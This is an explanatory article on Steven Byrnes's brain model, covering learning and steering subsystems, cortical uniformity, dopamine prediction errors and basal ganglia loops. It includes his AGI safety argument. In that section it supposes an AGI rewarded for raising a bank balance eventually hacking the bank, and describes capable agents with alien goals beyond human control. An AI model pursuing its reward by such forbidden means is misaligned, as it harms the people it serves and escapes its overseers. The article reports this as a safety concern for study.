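# Steven Byrnes's early model of the brain (2019 to 2021): cortex, basal ganglia and dopamine

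## What the posts claim and why Byrnes wrote them

Between 2019 and 2021, Steven Byrnes published a series of blog posts that set out a model of how the brain learns and makes decisions. The model divides the brain into two parts. The part Byrnes now calls the learning subsystem starts life with no useful content and acquires all of it through experience. The other part, the steering subsystem, consists of innate circuits that send rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem, and so shape what a person comes to want. Byrnes was thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the whole range of things human minds do. He wanted to know how people could give AGI safe motives if they one day build it on the brain's principles.

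Byrnes is a physicist by training. According to his website, he worked at Draper, a nonprofit laboratory in the Boston area, until 2021. He has done AGI safety research full time since March of that year, and is now at the Astera Institute. He told Liron Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* (2025), that he took up AGI safety as a hobby in 2018 or 2019. Then he heard a podcast in which Jeff Hawkins, the author of *On Intelligence*, argued that the whole outer sheet of the brain runs one learning algorithm and that Hawkins would soon understand it well enough to build AGI. As far as Byrnes could see, nobody in AI safety was asking what would follow if Hawkins was right, so he began teaching himself neuroscience to find out.

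### Terms from anatomy and machine learning

The neocortex is the folded, six-layered outer sheet that makes up most of the human brain and handles vision, language, reasoning and planning movement. The basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath it, help select among possible actions. The amygdala, a cluster of small regions deep in the side of the brain, helps trigger bodily reactions such as freezing or a racing heart. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, regulates hunger, temperature and hormones. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord, and its upper part, the midbrain, contains most of the cells that release the chemical messenger dopamine. Many neuroscientists interpret brief rises and dips in dopamine as the difference between the reward that arrives and the reward expected.

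Byrnes takes his three kinds of learning from computer science. In predictive learning, a system predicts its next input and corrects itself when the input arrives, so it needs no teacher. In reinforcement learning, it receives a score for what it did, without being told what would have been better. In supervised learning, it receives the output it should have given. *Big picture of phasic dopamine* (2021) illustrates the other two with a teacher who hands back a multiple-choice test. In reinforcement learning, the teacher might write only an overall grade, such as B+, or might grade each page, so the student knows which pages went badly but not which answers were wrong. In supervised learning, the teacher writes that the answer to question 72 was D and not B.

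### The posts and their author's warnings

The main posts appeared over less than two years.

- 2 October 2019, *Human instincts, symbol grounding, and the blank-slate neocortex*: Byrnes goes through a list of universal human instincts and finds none that requires innate content in the neocortex.
- 10 December 2019, *Predictive coding = RL + SL + Bayes + MPC*: a sketch of the neocortex's algorithm, which keeps the learned patterns that predict well and those that promise reward.
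- 22 April 2020, *Inner alignment in the brain*: innate circuits send rewards up to the neocortex and also respond to what comes back down.
- 14 September 2020, *My computational framework for the brain*: a summary of the model in seven principles.
- 26 October 2020, *Supervised learning of outputs in the brain*: innate circuits can detect after the event that a reaction, such as a flinch, should have come sooner, and can train the brain accordingly.
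- 19 November 2020, *Inner alignment in salt-starved rats*: Byrnes uses the model to explain experiments on animals.
- 25 March 2021, *My AGI threat model*: the safety argument on its own.
- 8 June 2021, *Big picture of phasic dopamine*: different parts of the brain receive different dopamine signals, and nearly the whole brain outside the hypothalamus and brainstem learns from scratch.
- 18 July 2021, *A model of decision-making in the brain (the short version)*: a condensed account of how the brain evaluates a plan.

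*Dopamine-supervised learning in mammals & fruit flies*, also from 2021, adds evidence from insects for a teaching signal that Byrnes had proposed in mammals. He admits that he has no "super solid case" for it in mammals.

That tone is typical. Byrnes described the September 2020 post as an attempt to paint a picture, not to justify it, let alone prove it, and he supplied almost no references. He wrote that the justification would have to be that every piece is plausible and that together the pieces explain everything known about psychology and neuroscience. This standard is hard to apply, strict as it sounds, because it does not specify which observation would refute the model.

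He has also corrected the posts heavily. In a 2022 comment on the September 2020 post, he advised readers to assume that every mention of reward in it was wrong in some way. In January 2023 he added a notice of "important errors" to the top of the June 2021 post, and he later wrote that practically everything in it about neuroanatomy was at least partly wrong. He still mostly stands by that post's arguments about function, such as why a brain would benefit from supervised learning or from more than one reward signal.

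### Seven principles and two subsystems

In the present terminology, the seven principles of September 2020 are these:

1. The brain consists of a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem.
2. All parts of the neocortex run roughly the same learning algorithm (cortical uniformity).
3. The neocortex learns from scratch, like an artificial neural network that starts with random weights.
4. Its algorithm searches among generative models, which are learned patterns that predict inputs, actions or the activity of other such patterns. It favors those that have predicted correctly and those that predict more reward.
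5. The steering subsystem guides the neocortex toward biologically useful behavior, mainly by sending rewards.
6. The neocortex is a black box to the steering subsystem, which makes steering difficult.
7. The steering subsystem's own algorithms remain largely unknown.

By 2022, Byrnes had come to regard learning from scratch as central to the whole picture. He still believed in cortical uniformity but considered it much less central.

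He also changed how he divided the brain into subsystems. In 2020 he grouped the neocortex with the regions that help it compute. *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering* (2022), the third part of his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, classifies regions only by whether they learn from scratch.

| | September 2020 | From 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning side | "Neocortex": the neocortex, hippocampus, and parts of the thalamus, basal ganglia and cerebellum | "Learning Subsystem": the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and most of the basal ganglia; over 90 percent of the brain by volume |
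| Steering side | "Subcortex": the hypothalamus, brainstem, amygdala and others | "Steering Subsystem": mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem |

In the June 2021 post, Byrnes tried out the hypothesis that the whole telencephalon, the embryonic division that includes the neocortex, basal ganglia and amygdala, learns from scratch. This moved the amygdala into the learning part of his model. He wrote that he had not dug far into the evidence, but that the amygdala immediately made more sense to him. If the amygdala learns when to trigger fear, the rest of the model has to include something that teaches it.

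In Byrnes's account, the steering subsystem works like the part of a tax program that lists which form to attach in which state. It holds many rules for specific situations: when cold, raise goosebumps; when undernourished, feel hunger and start rewarding the cortex for getting food. Some of these rules operate without learning. Mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects birds overhead and connects directly to another that makes them run. Other rules train the learning subsystem. In Byrnes's simplified example, humans and squirrels have broadly similar cortical algorithms, but a human brainstem rewards social status and a squirrel's rewards burying nuts in the fall.

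This model resembles the "triune brain", a theory that Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan developed and popularized in the 1960s and 1970s. It held that the brain evolved in three layers, each added on top of the last: a reptilian brain (brainstem and basal ganglia), a limbic system (amygdala, hippocampus and hypothalamus), and the neocortex. Byrnes calls the theory rubbish but concedes the resemblance. His version groups the basal ganglia with the cortex and the hypothalamus with the brainstem. It also drops the evolutionary sequence. The earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had precursors of all three layers, and Byrnes supposes that they already had a simple learning system controlled by a simple steering system. Later growth was mostly in the learning system: the telencephalon makes up 22 percent of a frog's brain, 51 percent of a chicken's and 87 percent of a human's.

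In Byrnes's model, every motive, including the wish for justice, ultimately comes from the steering subsystem. He therefore also rejects the lesson people often draw from the triune brain model, that noble aims come from the cortex and base urges from the regions below it.

### The steering problem

If all motives start with innate circuits, those circuits must somehow respond to situations that did not exist when they evolved. Byrnes gives the example of a person who has just lost a big bet and cannot repay a loan shark. The hypothalamus and brainstem ought to issue a punishment because this is bad, but only the learning subsystem has the concepts of a bet, a debt and a loan shark.

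The genome also could not specify a connection from the neurons for "debt" to the circuits that punish. Byrnes explained in April 2020 that the cortex stores each learned pattern in an essentially random set of neurons, so the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent "debt".

He has two partial answers. The first is that the steering subsystem has its own senses. Besides the visual cortex, the brain has a second visual system in the midbrain, the superior colliculus, and there are similar duplicates for touch, taste and smell. These innate systems recognize only a short list of things that mattered in evolution, such as faces, snakes, spiders, speech sounds and the view down from a great height. A newborn's midbrain can detect a face and turn the eyes toward it, or reward the cortex for looking at one, and the cortex then learns a great deal about faces. Byrnes thinks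 any designer would need both sets of senses, one to learn arbitrary patterns and the other to give innate reactions a trigger at a known location. The neuroscientist David Linden, by contrast, has cited the duplication as an example of evolution's clumsy design.

Innate senses cannot explain the loan shark case, though, because a debt has no characteristic look or smell. Byrnes explains it through the signals that the cortex sends down to the brainstem. People cringe when they expect pain. When they only imagine pain, or watch someone else suffer it, the cortex still sends a weak version of the same command, and innate circuits can detect that command without access to the thought behind it. When the borrower pictures a beating, the cortex sends a faint cringe command, and the brainstem responds with a punishment, even though its circuits contain nothing about money.

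Byrnes suggested that innate circuits might be unable to tell imagination, memory and empathy apart. If so, a single circuit could punish a strong prediction of low reward that alternates with a weak prediction of higher reward. This would produce jealousy when the weak prediction concerns another person, and loss aversion when it comes from memory. He offered this as speculation and did not test it in the posts.

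The weak point was the explanation of how the cortex learns to send such commands. Byrnes first supposed that the cortex would learn to predict a bodily reaction and, by predicting it, cause it. He then saw that the cortex could predict a reaction just as well without changing its own outputs. In 2020 he proposed instead that innate circuits reward the cortex for reacting early. By June 2021 he had withdrawn that idea too and replaced it with supervised training.

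### The argument about AGI safety

Programmers of a brain-like AGI would face the steering problem themselves, and Byrnes expects them to be unprepared. His reasoning, in a June 2021 post, is that engineers could plausibly copy the learning subsystem. It may have hundreds of small regions wired in a particular way, but maps of the brain's wiring keep improving, automated search can fill gaps, and experts all over the world are studying how the algorithm works.

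In 2020 Byrnes guessed that a machine learning expert could already program an equivalent of any circuit in the steering subsystem. The hard part was finding out what the dozens or hundreds of circuits do, and he knew of almost nobody who was explicitly trying to reverse-engineer them as a reward system. He therefore thought the copy of the learning subsystem was likely to come first. Researchers would then invent simple rewards for it and end up with highly capable agents whose goals were alien to people, with no reliable way to set those goals or even know them. Byrnes expected this to end in catastrophe. He wanted neuroscientists to work out the steering subsystem first and the neocortex second, "if at all".

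The argument assumes that an AGI can be intelligent without having human motives. If intelligence required a full set of human drives, a system built with a crude reward would fail harmlessly. Byrnes replies that intelligence probably requires some innate drives, such as curiosity, but not the social instincts behind compassion and guilt. His main evidence is high-functioning sociopaths, who can understand ethics perfectly well without caring about it. He adds that people with autism or schizophrenia differ widely in their social drives and still have general intelligence. These cases show that a mind can be intelligent without the typical set of social instincts, but they are weaker evidence that it can be intelligent without any, because, as Byrnes notes, sociopaths are still more interested in manipulating people than toys.

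Hawkins shares the two-part view of the brain but draws the opposite conclusion about danger. Byrnes paraphrases him as saying that a neocortex alone has no goals and is as harmless as a map on a table. Byrnes answers that nobody plans to run a neocortex alone. A useful AGI will have some steering part, and its safety depends on what that part rewards. A reward for increasing a bank balance, for instance, would work well until the system became competent enough to hack into the bank.

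Byrnes still holds the argument. In his review of 2025, *My AGI safety research*, he writes that his main threat model has not changed since 2019. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) calls for research on how to design reward functions, and its companion, *Reward Function Design*, treats human social instincts as evidence that a reward function need not produce a ruthless agent. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), he describes a slot for the reward function in the source code and says that no one knows what to put there.

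The rise of large language models (LLMs) has made it clearer that the argument depends on a forecast of which method AI developers will use, which neuroscience cannot settle. Byrnes thinks that LLMs get their abilities mostly from imitating human writing, whereas the brain relies on reinforcement learning and planning, and he expects AI to move to the brain's method eventually. He estimates that superintelligence of that kind is 5 to 25 years away, but allows that it could take less time or more. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), he said that how much LLMs can do would probably have surprised him, and he took back his earlier prediction that they would plateau.

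The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, in an essay for *Asterisk*, also argues that Byrnes's model has little to offer AI safety if LLMs suffice for general intelligence. He nonetheless adopts the model's two subsystems. He had proposed in 2016 that evolution equipped the brain with many specialized training signals, and he believes that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have barely explored what to train for. His counterpart to the loan shark example is a scientist who feels shame after making a mistake in front of an admired colleague, although no innate circuit contains the concept of a colleague. Byrnes wrote in 2020 that he had seen nobody treat steering as a problem to solve, but Marblestone names a precedent from 2012. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman modeled how an infant with an innate detector for one object moving another could learn to recognize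 hands, and from hands learn where other people are looking.

In support, Marblestone cites a 2023 study in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution packed those regions with special-purpose circuits, but it doesn't settle whether the cortex really starts out empty. Marblestone is a sympathetic reader who commented on drafts of the 2021 posts and sent Byrnes the fruit fly evidence, but he calls the theory "far from validated in its details". He thinks testing it would take very large brain-mapping projects, and he would like to see a comparison of the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts.

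## The computational case: one cortical algorithm that learns by prediction

Byrnes relies more on reasoning about algorithms than on experiments to support his claim that the cortex starts out empty. He argues that the neocortex runs roughly one learning algorithm throughout, has to learn everything useful it does, and learns mainly by predicting what comes next.

### One algorithm in every region

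The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed cortical uniformity in 1978. The regions of the neocortex that handle sound, touch, movement and language have much the same layers, cell types and internal connections. Mountcastle inferred that they all perform the same operation, and that a region becomes visual or motor because of what it is connected to.

*How uniform is the neocortex?* (2020) collects evidence that a region's inputs largely determine what it does. When experimenters fed visual signals into the auditory cortex of infant ferrets, it developed into a working visual system. Blind people can learn to read Braille with the help of their visual cortex. Another possible explanation is that each region contains several innate programs and the type of input triggers one of them, much as a stem cell develops according to its surroundings. The ferret result fits this explanation about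 as well as it fits Mountcastle's. Braille fits it less well, because the visual cortex cannot have evolved a program for reading with the fingers.

Byrnes adds an argument from anatomy in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022, revised 2026), the second part of his introductory series. Some older parts of the cortex have three layers instead of six, with fairly continuous gradations between the two. Nobody could turn a sorting program into an unrelated program by small steps and have a useful program at every step. An algorithm can change gradually and stay useful throughout if only its settings change.

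He attaches two caveats to uniformity. One is that settings such as the density of each type of neuron or the threshold for forming a new connection vary by region. Any learning algorithm needs this kind of tuning. Suppose it has seen the sequence A, B, C only twice, or 72 times followed by two exceptions. How strongly it should predict C the next time it sees A and B depends on how regular the subject matter is, and presumably differs between images and muscle movements.

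The other caveat is that the genome specifies a rough wiring diagram, which brings related streams of information together. For instance, it connects the area that sends commands to the toes with the area that senses where the toes are, and the brain learns the rest. Another of Byrnes's posts, *Predictive coding and motor control*, describes Ian Waterman, who had to manage without this shortcut after he lost all sense of his body's position at 19. He taught himself to walk and write by watching his limbs, but he had to concentrate constantly, and he collapsed if the room went dark.

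Both caveats are reasonable, but together they can account for almost any difference between regions that an anatomist might report. In Byrnes's most testable version of the hypothesis, a researcher who knew exactly how one area worked would be well on the way to knowing how all the others work.

The best recent evidence on the cortex's cell types comes from molecular atlases of the whole mouse brain. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a review of the atlases, reports that the learning regions (the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum) largely repeat the same cell types with modest local variations. Neuroscientists had expected great variety in the cortex, and one estimate ran to 1,000 types. The greatest variety is in deep steering regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, as Marblestone noted in support of Byrnes, and most small subregions there have their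 own types. The number of types rises rapidly with the number of neurons in the steering regions, but only slightly in the learning regions. The review attributes this to the jobs the steering regions do. Swallowing alone requires a circuit that activates dozens of head muscles in sequence and keeps track of breathing, and there are hundreds of such routines.

The review's interpretation is not independent of Byrnes, because its two authors thank him for inspiring the idea of the subsystems and for helping with the writing. The atlases support the view that the cortex consists of repeated parts, but they cannot show that those parts start without content, because evolution could have stored innate knowledge in the connections between ordinary cells.

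### Starting with nothing useful

A part of the brain learns from scratch, in Byrnes's sense, if its first outputs help the animal no more often than chance would. Byrnes thinks the cortex is an extremely sophisticated memory system, able to link patterns and query itself. He thinks that, like any memory system, it is useless until it has stored something to recall.

Byrnes gave up the term "blank slate" because much about a system that learns from scratch is innate, including its learning rules, wiring diagram and settings. Learning from scratch can even produce behavior that people would rightly call instinctive. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge whether a song is good but has no instructions for singing one. The rest of its brain could learn to sing a good song by trial and error.

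One of Byrnes's arguments is that the cortex must be able to build concepts it did not inherit, because people can learn about the components of a rocket engine, which played no part in human evolution. In the September 2020 post, he asked why building concepts could not be all the cortex does, from the very beginning. This makes it conceivable that the cortex starts with no concepts, but it does not rule out a cortex that inherits some and adds others.

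Another argument starts from the size of the genome. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, contains about 50 billion tiny neurons called granule cells. They appear to mix incoming signals in many combinations, so that similar inputs activate different cells. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, which is less than a fifth of a bit per granule cell even if it encoded nothing else. Byrnes infers that each granule cell connects to a random selection of nearby inputs. If so, the neurons that receive the mixed signals have to learn what they mean, because evolution could not have fixed those meanings in advance. He believes that many areas of the neocortex mix their inputs in the same way.

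Given these numbers, the genome can't specify every connection separately, but a short genetic rule could still produce orderly structure when the tissue repeats it. A neuroscientist who commented on the post gave evidence of such order. Neighboring cells in the input layer of the cortex respond to similar things, so a random mixture of them would still carry predictable information. Neurons in the visual cortex also responded selectively to edges at particular angles in animals that had never seen anything because experimenters had sewn their eyelids shut.

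Byrnes allows for learning before birth. Waves of spontaneous activity pass across the retina during development, and he suggests they might serve as artificial training data. This could account for the sewn eyelids, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to test, since a structure present at birth no longer counts against it. The commenter asked when a brain is supposed to be "initialized". Byrnes proposed a different test, which was whether a program that did everything useful the neocortex does, and for the same reasons, might look like a program that learns from scratch. The commenter agreed that it might, but still doubted that the brain would have evolved without a head start.

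Evidence from newborns is also difficult to interpret. If the cortex is useless at birth, the brainstem and hypothalamus must control whatever a newborn does well. Blumberg and Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, and gains control slowly over the first year and beyond. But researchers have disagreed for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue or just stick out their tongues at anything interesting. By three months, a baby has had about 4 million waking seconds in which to learn.

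Byrnes says that his confidence comes mainly from his own attempts to explain facts about psychology, rather than from any of this. For years he has worked under the assumption that the cortex learns from scratch, and he keeps finding explanations he likes. That gives him a reason to continue, but it is weak evidence for anyone else, because he judges which explanations succeed.

Learning from scratch does not depend on uniformity. Byrnes points out that a cortex with 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 places would still learn from scratch. A cortex could also run one algorithm everywhere and still inherit useful content, like a pretrained artificial network, which is roughly what researchers mean by "evolutionary pretraining". Byrnes rejects this idea and treats uniformity as evidence for learning from scratch. If one algorithm does vision in one place and language in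 another, the obvious explanation is that it learned different things.

It is unclear what most neuroscientists think. Jaime Sevilla and Pablo Villalobos (2021), in *Survey on cortical uniformity*, sent three questions to 135 invited conference speakers and received six replies. Most of those who answered the relevant question thought that the genome specifies only the location, size and general connections of each area, not how it processes information. All six thought that even a rough understanding of the neocortex would require studying every area in depth. Six replies are too few to generalize from, but they illustrate that a person can lean toward Byrnes on learning and against him on uniformity.

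Byrnes finds the closest published match to his view in *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017), where Ellis and Solms argue on developmental and genetic grounds that the neocortex cannot contain innate cognitive modules. He counts Steven Pinker and most evolutionary psychologists as opponents.

### How generative models compete

In December 2019, Byrnes sketched what the cortical algorithm might do. The cortex runs many generative models at once, each predicting something about what is happening or about to happen, including what the person will do. The models compete for prominence, and the winners determine beliefs and actions. He lettered the parts of the process as follows:

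- (a) Proposal: the cortex generates many candidate models in parallel.
- (b) Predicting the senses: a model loses prominence when it wrongly predicts what the person sees, hears or feels. Most of a person's knowledge of the world comes from this process.
- (c) Predicting the body: a model must also predict signals such as pain, hunger, pleasure and reward. To believe that cookies are yummy is to predict a certain signal on eating one.
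- (d) Fitting in: a model gains prominence if it is compatible with models that are already active or have done well in similar situations. These serve as the person's prior beliefs.
- (e) Promising reward: a model gains prominence if it predicts that a large reward is coming.

When someone tosses you an apple, the model that identifies it as an apple stays active throughout, while the cortex keeps revising the model of how you will reach out and catch it. If you have learned through (c) that giving speeches leads to embarrassment, the idea of giving one tomorrow immediately loses points under (e), without your having to imagine the whole evening.

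A hungry person who receives an unmarked gift box doesn't expect to find food in it, and a person in a noisy room doesn't expect to find earplugs. This is a problem for process (e), because if models gain prominence by predicting reward, both people should expect what they want. Yet the hungry person does choose to get up and eat, and Byrnes wanted one process to explain both facts.

His answer was that reward acts mainly as a tiebreaker. The senses and prior beliefs usually favor one account of what is in the world, so reward has little effect on what you believe about it. Predictions about your own actions are different because they make themselves true. If you predict that you will go to the kitchen, you go, and if you predict that you will stay in your chair, you stay. Either prediction would be accurate, so the expectation of food tips the balance toward the kitchen.

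The box is an awkward example for this answer, because the senses give little information about what is in an unmarked box. Byrnes's later correction handles the example better. He now thinks that reward works through a different mechanism from (b), (c) and (d), one that involves other parts of the brain, mainly the basal ganglia, and that those three processes have something close to a veto. In a later exchange with a reader, he limited the influence of reward largely to the frontal lobe, which chooses actions and thoughts. The rest of the cortex only has to predict accurately. On this version, hunger can make a person go to the kitchen without making them believe there is food in the box.

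Byrnes also used the original scheme to explain self-deception. Someone takes Emma's lollipop because they are hungry, then thinks of a more flattering explanation, that Emma probably wanted them to have it. The person expects social approval for this explanation, so process (e) favors it. Process (b) should eliminate it, but the only evidence is the person's memory, which the explanation has already helped to shape.

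### Combining models, and the contrast with predictive processing

The models must be able to combine, because people constantly think of things they have never encountered. In Byrnes's example of a purple jar, one model stands for "purple" and another for "jar". Each is a set of predictions, with confidence levels, that certain inputs or other models are on or off. If the two models do not contradict each other, the cortex can make a new model that predicts both are active. It can also arrange models in sequence or in layers. For example, a model of the number 85 predicts an 8 next to a 5, and the model of an 8 predicts certain curves. Some combinations fail, such as stationary dancing, and anyone who tries to imagine it can feel the two sets of predictions conflict.

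Byrnes's account resembles predictive processing, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark, in which the brain works by minimizing its prediction errors. Byrnes took from it the emphasis on generative models, but his account is about the neocortex rather than the whole brain, and it has many competing models instead of a single prior. He concedes that this second difference may be only one of emphasis, since a single probability distribution can represent many scenarios at once.

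The more important disagreement is about whether predictions and motor commands are fundamentally the same thing. In Friston's version, a command to move is a strong prediction of how the movement will feel, so your toe wiggles because you predict that it will. Byrnes thinks that predictions and commands start out separate and that the cortex often learns to link them. It tries many pairings and discards those whose predictions fail, until a single pattern produces both. Some predictions are never paired with a command. For example, if you lie still while a masseuse wiggles your toe, you predict the feeling without causing the movement.

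He likewise objects to the claim that people eat because they have a "prior" that hungry people eat soon. That merges (d), what a person expects, with (e), what a person wants. In 2020 he nevertheless described the cortex as doing "planning by probabilistic inference", which means predicting one's own actions like any other unknown. By 2022 he would probably have dropped the phrase. He thought the brain does something of the kind but mostly works differently.

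### Ten computations and an alien classifier

In 2014, Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean argued against cortical uniformity in *The Atoms of Neural Computation*, a commentary in *Science*. They listed ten computations that they thought the neocortex performs with different machinery. Byrnes (2020), in *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity*, tried to show that one algorithm could perform all ten.

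They suggested that working memory might depend on networks in the prefrontal cortex that settle into stable patterns of activity. Byrnes suggested that active models simply fade when they fall out of use, though he said he had not really looked into it. For decision making, they proposed reinforcement learning together with networks in which one option suppresses the rest. Byrnes assigned the reinforcement learning to the basal ganglia and attributed the suppression to contradictions between models. His account keeps the cortex uniform partly by placing specialized machinery outside it, in the basal ganglia.

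The hardest item is variable binding, attaching a particular value to a general slot, as when a word fills the role of subject in a sentence. Byrnes's example was "You jump". The model for "you" predicts that the "noun" model is active, the model for "jump" predicts a verb, and a further model predicts a noun followed by a verb, with the noun as subject. The cortex combines these models as it does for the purple jar. But a sentence with one noun is an easy case. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" use the same words and the same parts of speech, so the cortex must also record which noun has which role, which is the problem Marcus and his colleagues raised. Byrnes's models can represent order, which may be enough, but he did not work through such a case. He later added a warning that the post contains mistakes and confusions.

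A reader of the September 2020 post complained more generally that Byrnes listed candidate answers without explaining why they were more promising than the nearby alternatives. Byrnes replied that he didn't have even one detailed model of the brain, let alone several to choose between, and was still trying to work one out.

He then offered an analogy in which aliens drop a trained image classifier on a world without machine learning. Ninety percent of scientists study its parts, and find one that detects corners and another that detects red circles on green backgrounds. They keep making discoveries but never arrive at a theory. The other ten percent work out that a simple procedure produced the classifier by adjusting it to fit labeled examples. The first group's findings are also correct, but only the second group can expect to finish explaining the classifier.

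The analogy explains why Byrnes looks for a learning algorithm, but it depends on the cortex being the product of one. If evolution designed many of the parts individually, the first group's catalog would be the right explanation. The analogy also doesn't answer the reader's complaint, because it gives no reason to prefer Byrnes's algorithm to another that also learns from scratch.

Marblestone, who has since adopted Byrnes's division of the brain into two subsystems, describes the cortex in his *Asterisk* essay as a learning machine that starts out a bit like an untrained neural network. He also thinks its inherited architecture is partly responsible for complex thought.

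### The forecast about the route to AGI

In October 2020, Byrnes saw a more than 50 percent chance that reverse-engineering the neocortex would be the first route to AGI. He thought he might be the only person on the forum he was writing on who believed this. One of his reasons was that neuroscience is an active field that is all but guaranteed to produce algorithms capable of AGI if it finishes reverse-engineering the neocortex. He found the neocortex's uniformity a stronger reason, arguing that if a single algorithm can learn languages, image recognition and calculus, there is a limit to how complicated it can be. He also thought researchers already vaguely understood the algorithm, though he admitted that this might be a beginner's overconfidence.

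Uniformity also affected how soon Byrnes expected AGI. He guessed that once a scientist had the exact algorithm for one part of the neocortex, superhuman AGI would be years away but not decades. If every region worked differently, researchers would have to repeat the discovery many times.

Large language models now lead the field, and little of their architecture is based on the brain. Byrnes still expects AI to move to the brain's method, but he is less strict about how it will get there. He wrote in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that he does not expect LLMs to scale to superintelligence. As Marblestone describes his view, AI researchers will naturally converge on the same broad type of architecture that evolution found. They could do that by reinventing the algorithm, without learning it from neuroscience.

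His argument that the algorithm is within reach now relies on learning from scratch, and no longer on uniformity either. He argues that a learning algorithm is far simpler than what it learns, so researchers need to understand only the algorithm. He adds that human brains invented quantum mechanics, which he can imagine a simple, general algorithm doing but not a vast collection of special-purpose parts. He says researchers might take 5, 20 or 100 years to understand the learning parts of the brain well enough.

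One reader objected that people expect AGI soon only because LLMs have succeeded, and that without this success there is little reason to think neuroscience, an old field, will find the brain's algorithm in the next decade. Byrnes answers that today's systems are still not AGI. In the January 2026 announcement of his revised series, his test is whether an AI could found a company and build it over years to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help.

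By that test, the 2020 forecast is still undecided. But the success of artificial networks has weakened one of the reasons for it, by showing that engineers can find powerful general methods without first working out how the cortex does it. *How uniform is the neocortex?* treats the same success as evidence for uniformity, because one general method can learn to classify images, synthesize speech and play Go.

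## Recordings and wiring in mammals: dopamine and the basal ganglia

Predictive learning can give an animal knowledge of the world, but it does not make the animal want anything. In Byrnes's model, the steering subsystem shapes wants largely through dopamine. Neuroscientists have recorded from dopamine neurons for decades, so experiments can test this part of the model more directly than its claims about the cortex.

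### Schultz's monkeys and temporal difference learning

Most of the midbrain's dopamine neurons lie in two neighboring regions, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. The neurons' output fibers release dopamine in distant parts of the brain.

In the 1980s and 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys while giving them juice. Unexpected juice caused a burst of activity. Once the monkeys had learned that a flash of light came just before the juice, the neurons burst at the light and no longer at the juice. If the light flashed and no juice followed, activity dropped below its usual level when the juice was due. Hollerman and Schultz (1998) recorded the neurons while monkeys were learning and found that the responses changed along with the monkeys' predictions.

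This pattern resembles a method from computer science. In temporal difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton invented in the 1980s, a program learns to estimate the total reward it can expect from now on. This estimate is the "value" of its situation. Suppose a chess program rates its position as very bad, and one move later finds itself in a very good one. It should conclude that the earlier position was better than it looked, and it can do so without waiting for the end of the game. At each step it calculates

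error = reward now + value now − previous value

and moves the previous value in the direction of the error. Montague (1996), with Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski, had already proposed that dopamine neurons deliver information about predictions of this kind. In a celebrated paper of 1997, Schultz, Dayan and Montague matched the recordings to the TD error. If the juice is worth 1 and the monkey expects nothing after it, the formula gives these results:

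| Event | Reward now | Value now | Previous value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected juice | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Light that predicts juice | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Expected juice arrives | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected juice fails to arrive | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The match is impressive, but it is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the brain learns from this signal. It also doesn't show that the brain calculates the signal by TD learning, because other formulas give the same four numbers.

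### Findings that did not fit

*Big picture of phasic dopamine* lists several findings that simple TD learning does not explain. One is that, in the middle of training, the response to the light grows faster than the response to the juice shrinks. In the simplest case, the formula says these changes should be equal. If the monkey has partly learned what the light means, so that the light has a value of 0.3, the error should be +0.3 at the light and +0.7 at the juice, and any further increase in the first should be matched by an equal decrease in the second.

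Some dopamine neurons also fire when something unpleasant happens, although a bad surprise should make them go quiet. Schultz (2016) argued that this firing is an early component of the brief dopamine response, which reflects how intense a stimulus is, before a later component reflects its value. Punishments also cause a dip in dopamine even when the animal fully expects them and the prediction error should be zero. Byrnes suggested that the brain may limit how negative a prediction can become, so that an animal never accepts a terrible situation as normal.

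Dopamine also affects motivation. Animals that have lost the dopamine in their forebrain stop looking for food and eventually starve, but they still eat food placed in their mouths. If dopamine only supported learning, an animal without it should keep searching where it had already learned to find food. Byrnes therefore thinks dopamine influences current choices as well as future ones.

### Loops through the basal ganglia

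A classic 1986 paper described a circuit that runs from the cortex to the striatum, the main input structure of the basal ganglia. The circuit continues to the pallidum, then to the thalamus in the middle of the brain, and back to the part of the cortex where it began. Many of these loops run side by side in the brain.

In 2000 the anatomist Larry Swanson argued that nearly the whole telencephalon has this layout. Some parts of the amygdala resemble cortex and others resemble striatum. The lateral septum has the cells and connections expected of a striatum for the hippocampus. Byrnes concluded that these very different-looking structures might all perform variations of one calculation. He called this a "family resemblance" rather than uniformity, partly because the neocortex has more layers than the hippocampus and partly because he had not looked into how much the striatum varies.

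Wiring diagrams show which regions can influence each other, but they cannot show what a loop calculates, because two circuits with the same layout can follow different learning rules. In Byrnes's own model, loops with the same layout differ in this way, with some using reinforcement learning and others using supervised learning.

He offered a "toy model" of what a loop does:

1. The cortex proposes a thought or an action.
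2. The striatum estimates how good the proposal is in the present context.
3. The pallidum amplifies the better proposals and suppresses the worse ones, and the result returns to the cortex through the thalamus.
4. If dopamine then rises, the loop becomes more active the next time a similar situation comes up. If dopamine dips, the loop becomes less active.

A person walking past an alley might remember that there is a new ice cream shop down it. The thought is welcome, so dopamine rises. In the cortex, the rise strengthens the link between the alley and the shop, so the thought comes to mind more readily next time. In the striatum, it raises the estimate for that thought, which makes it more likely to be selected over others. Byrnes admitted that the two changes are partly redundant.
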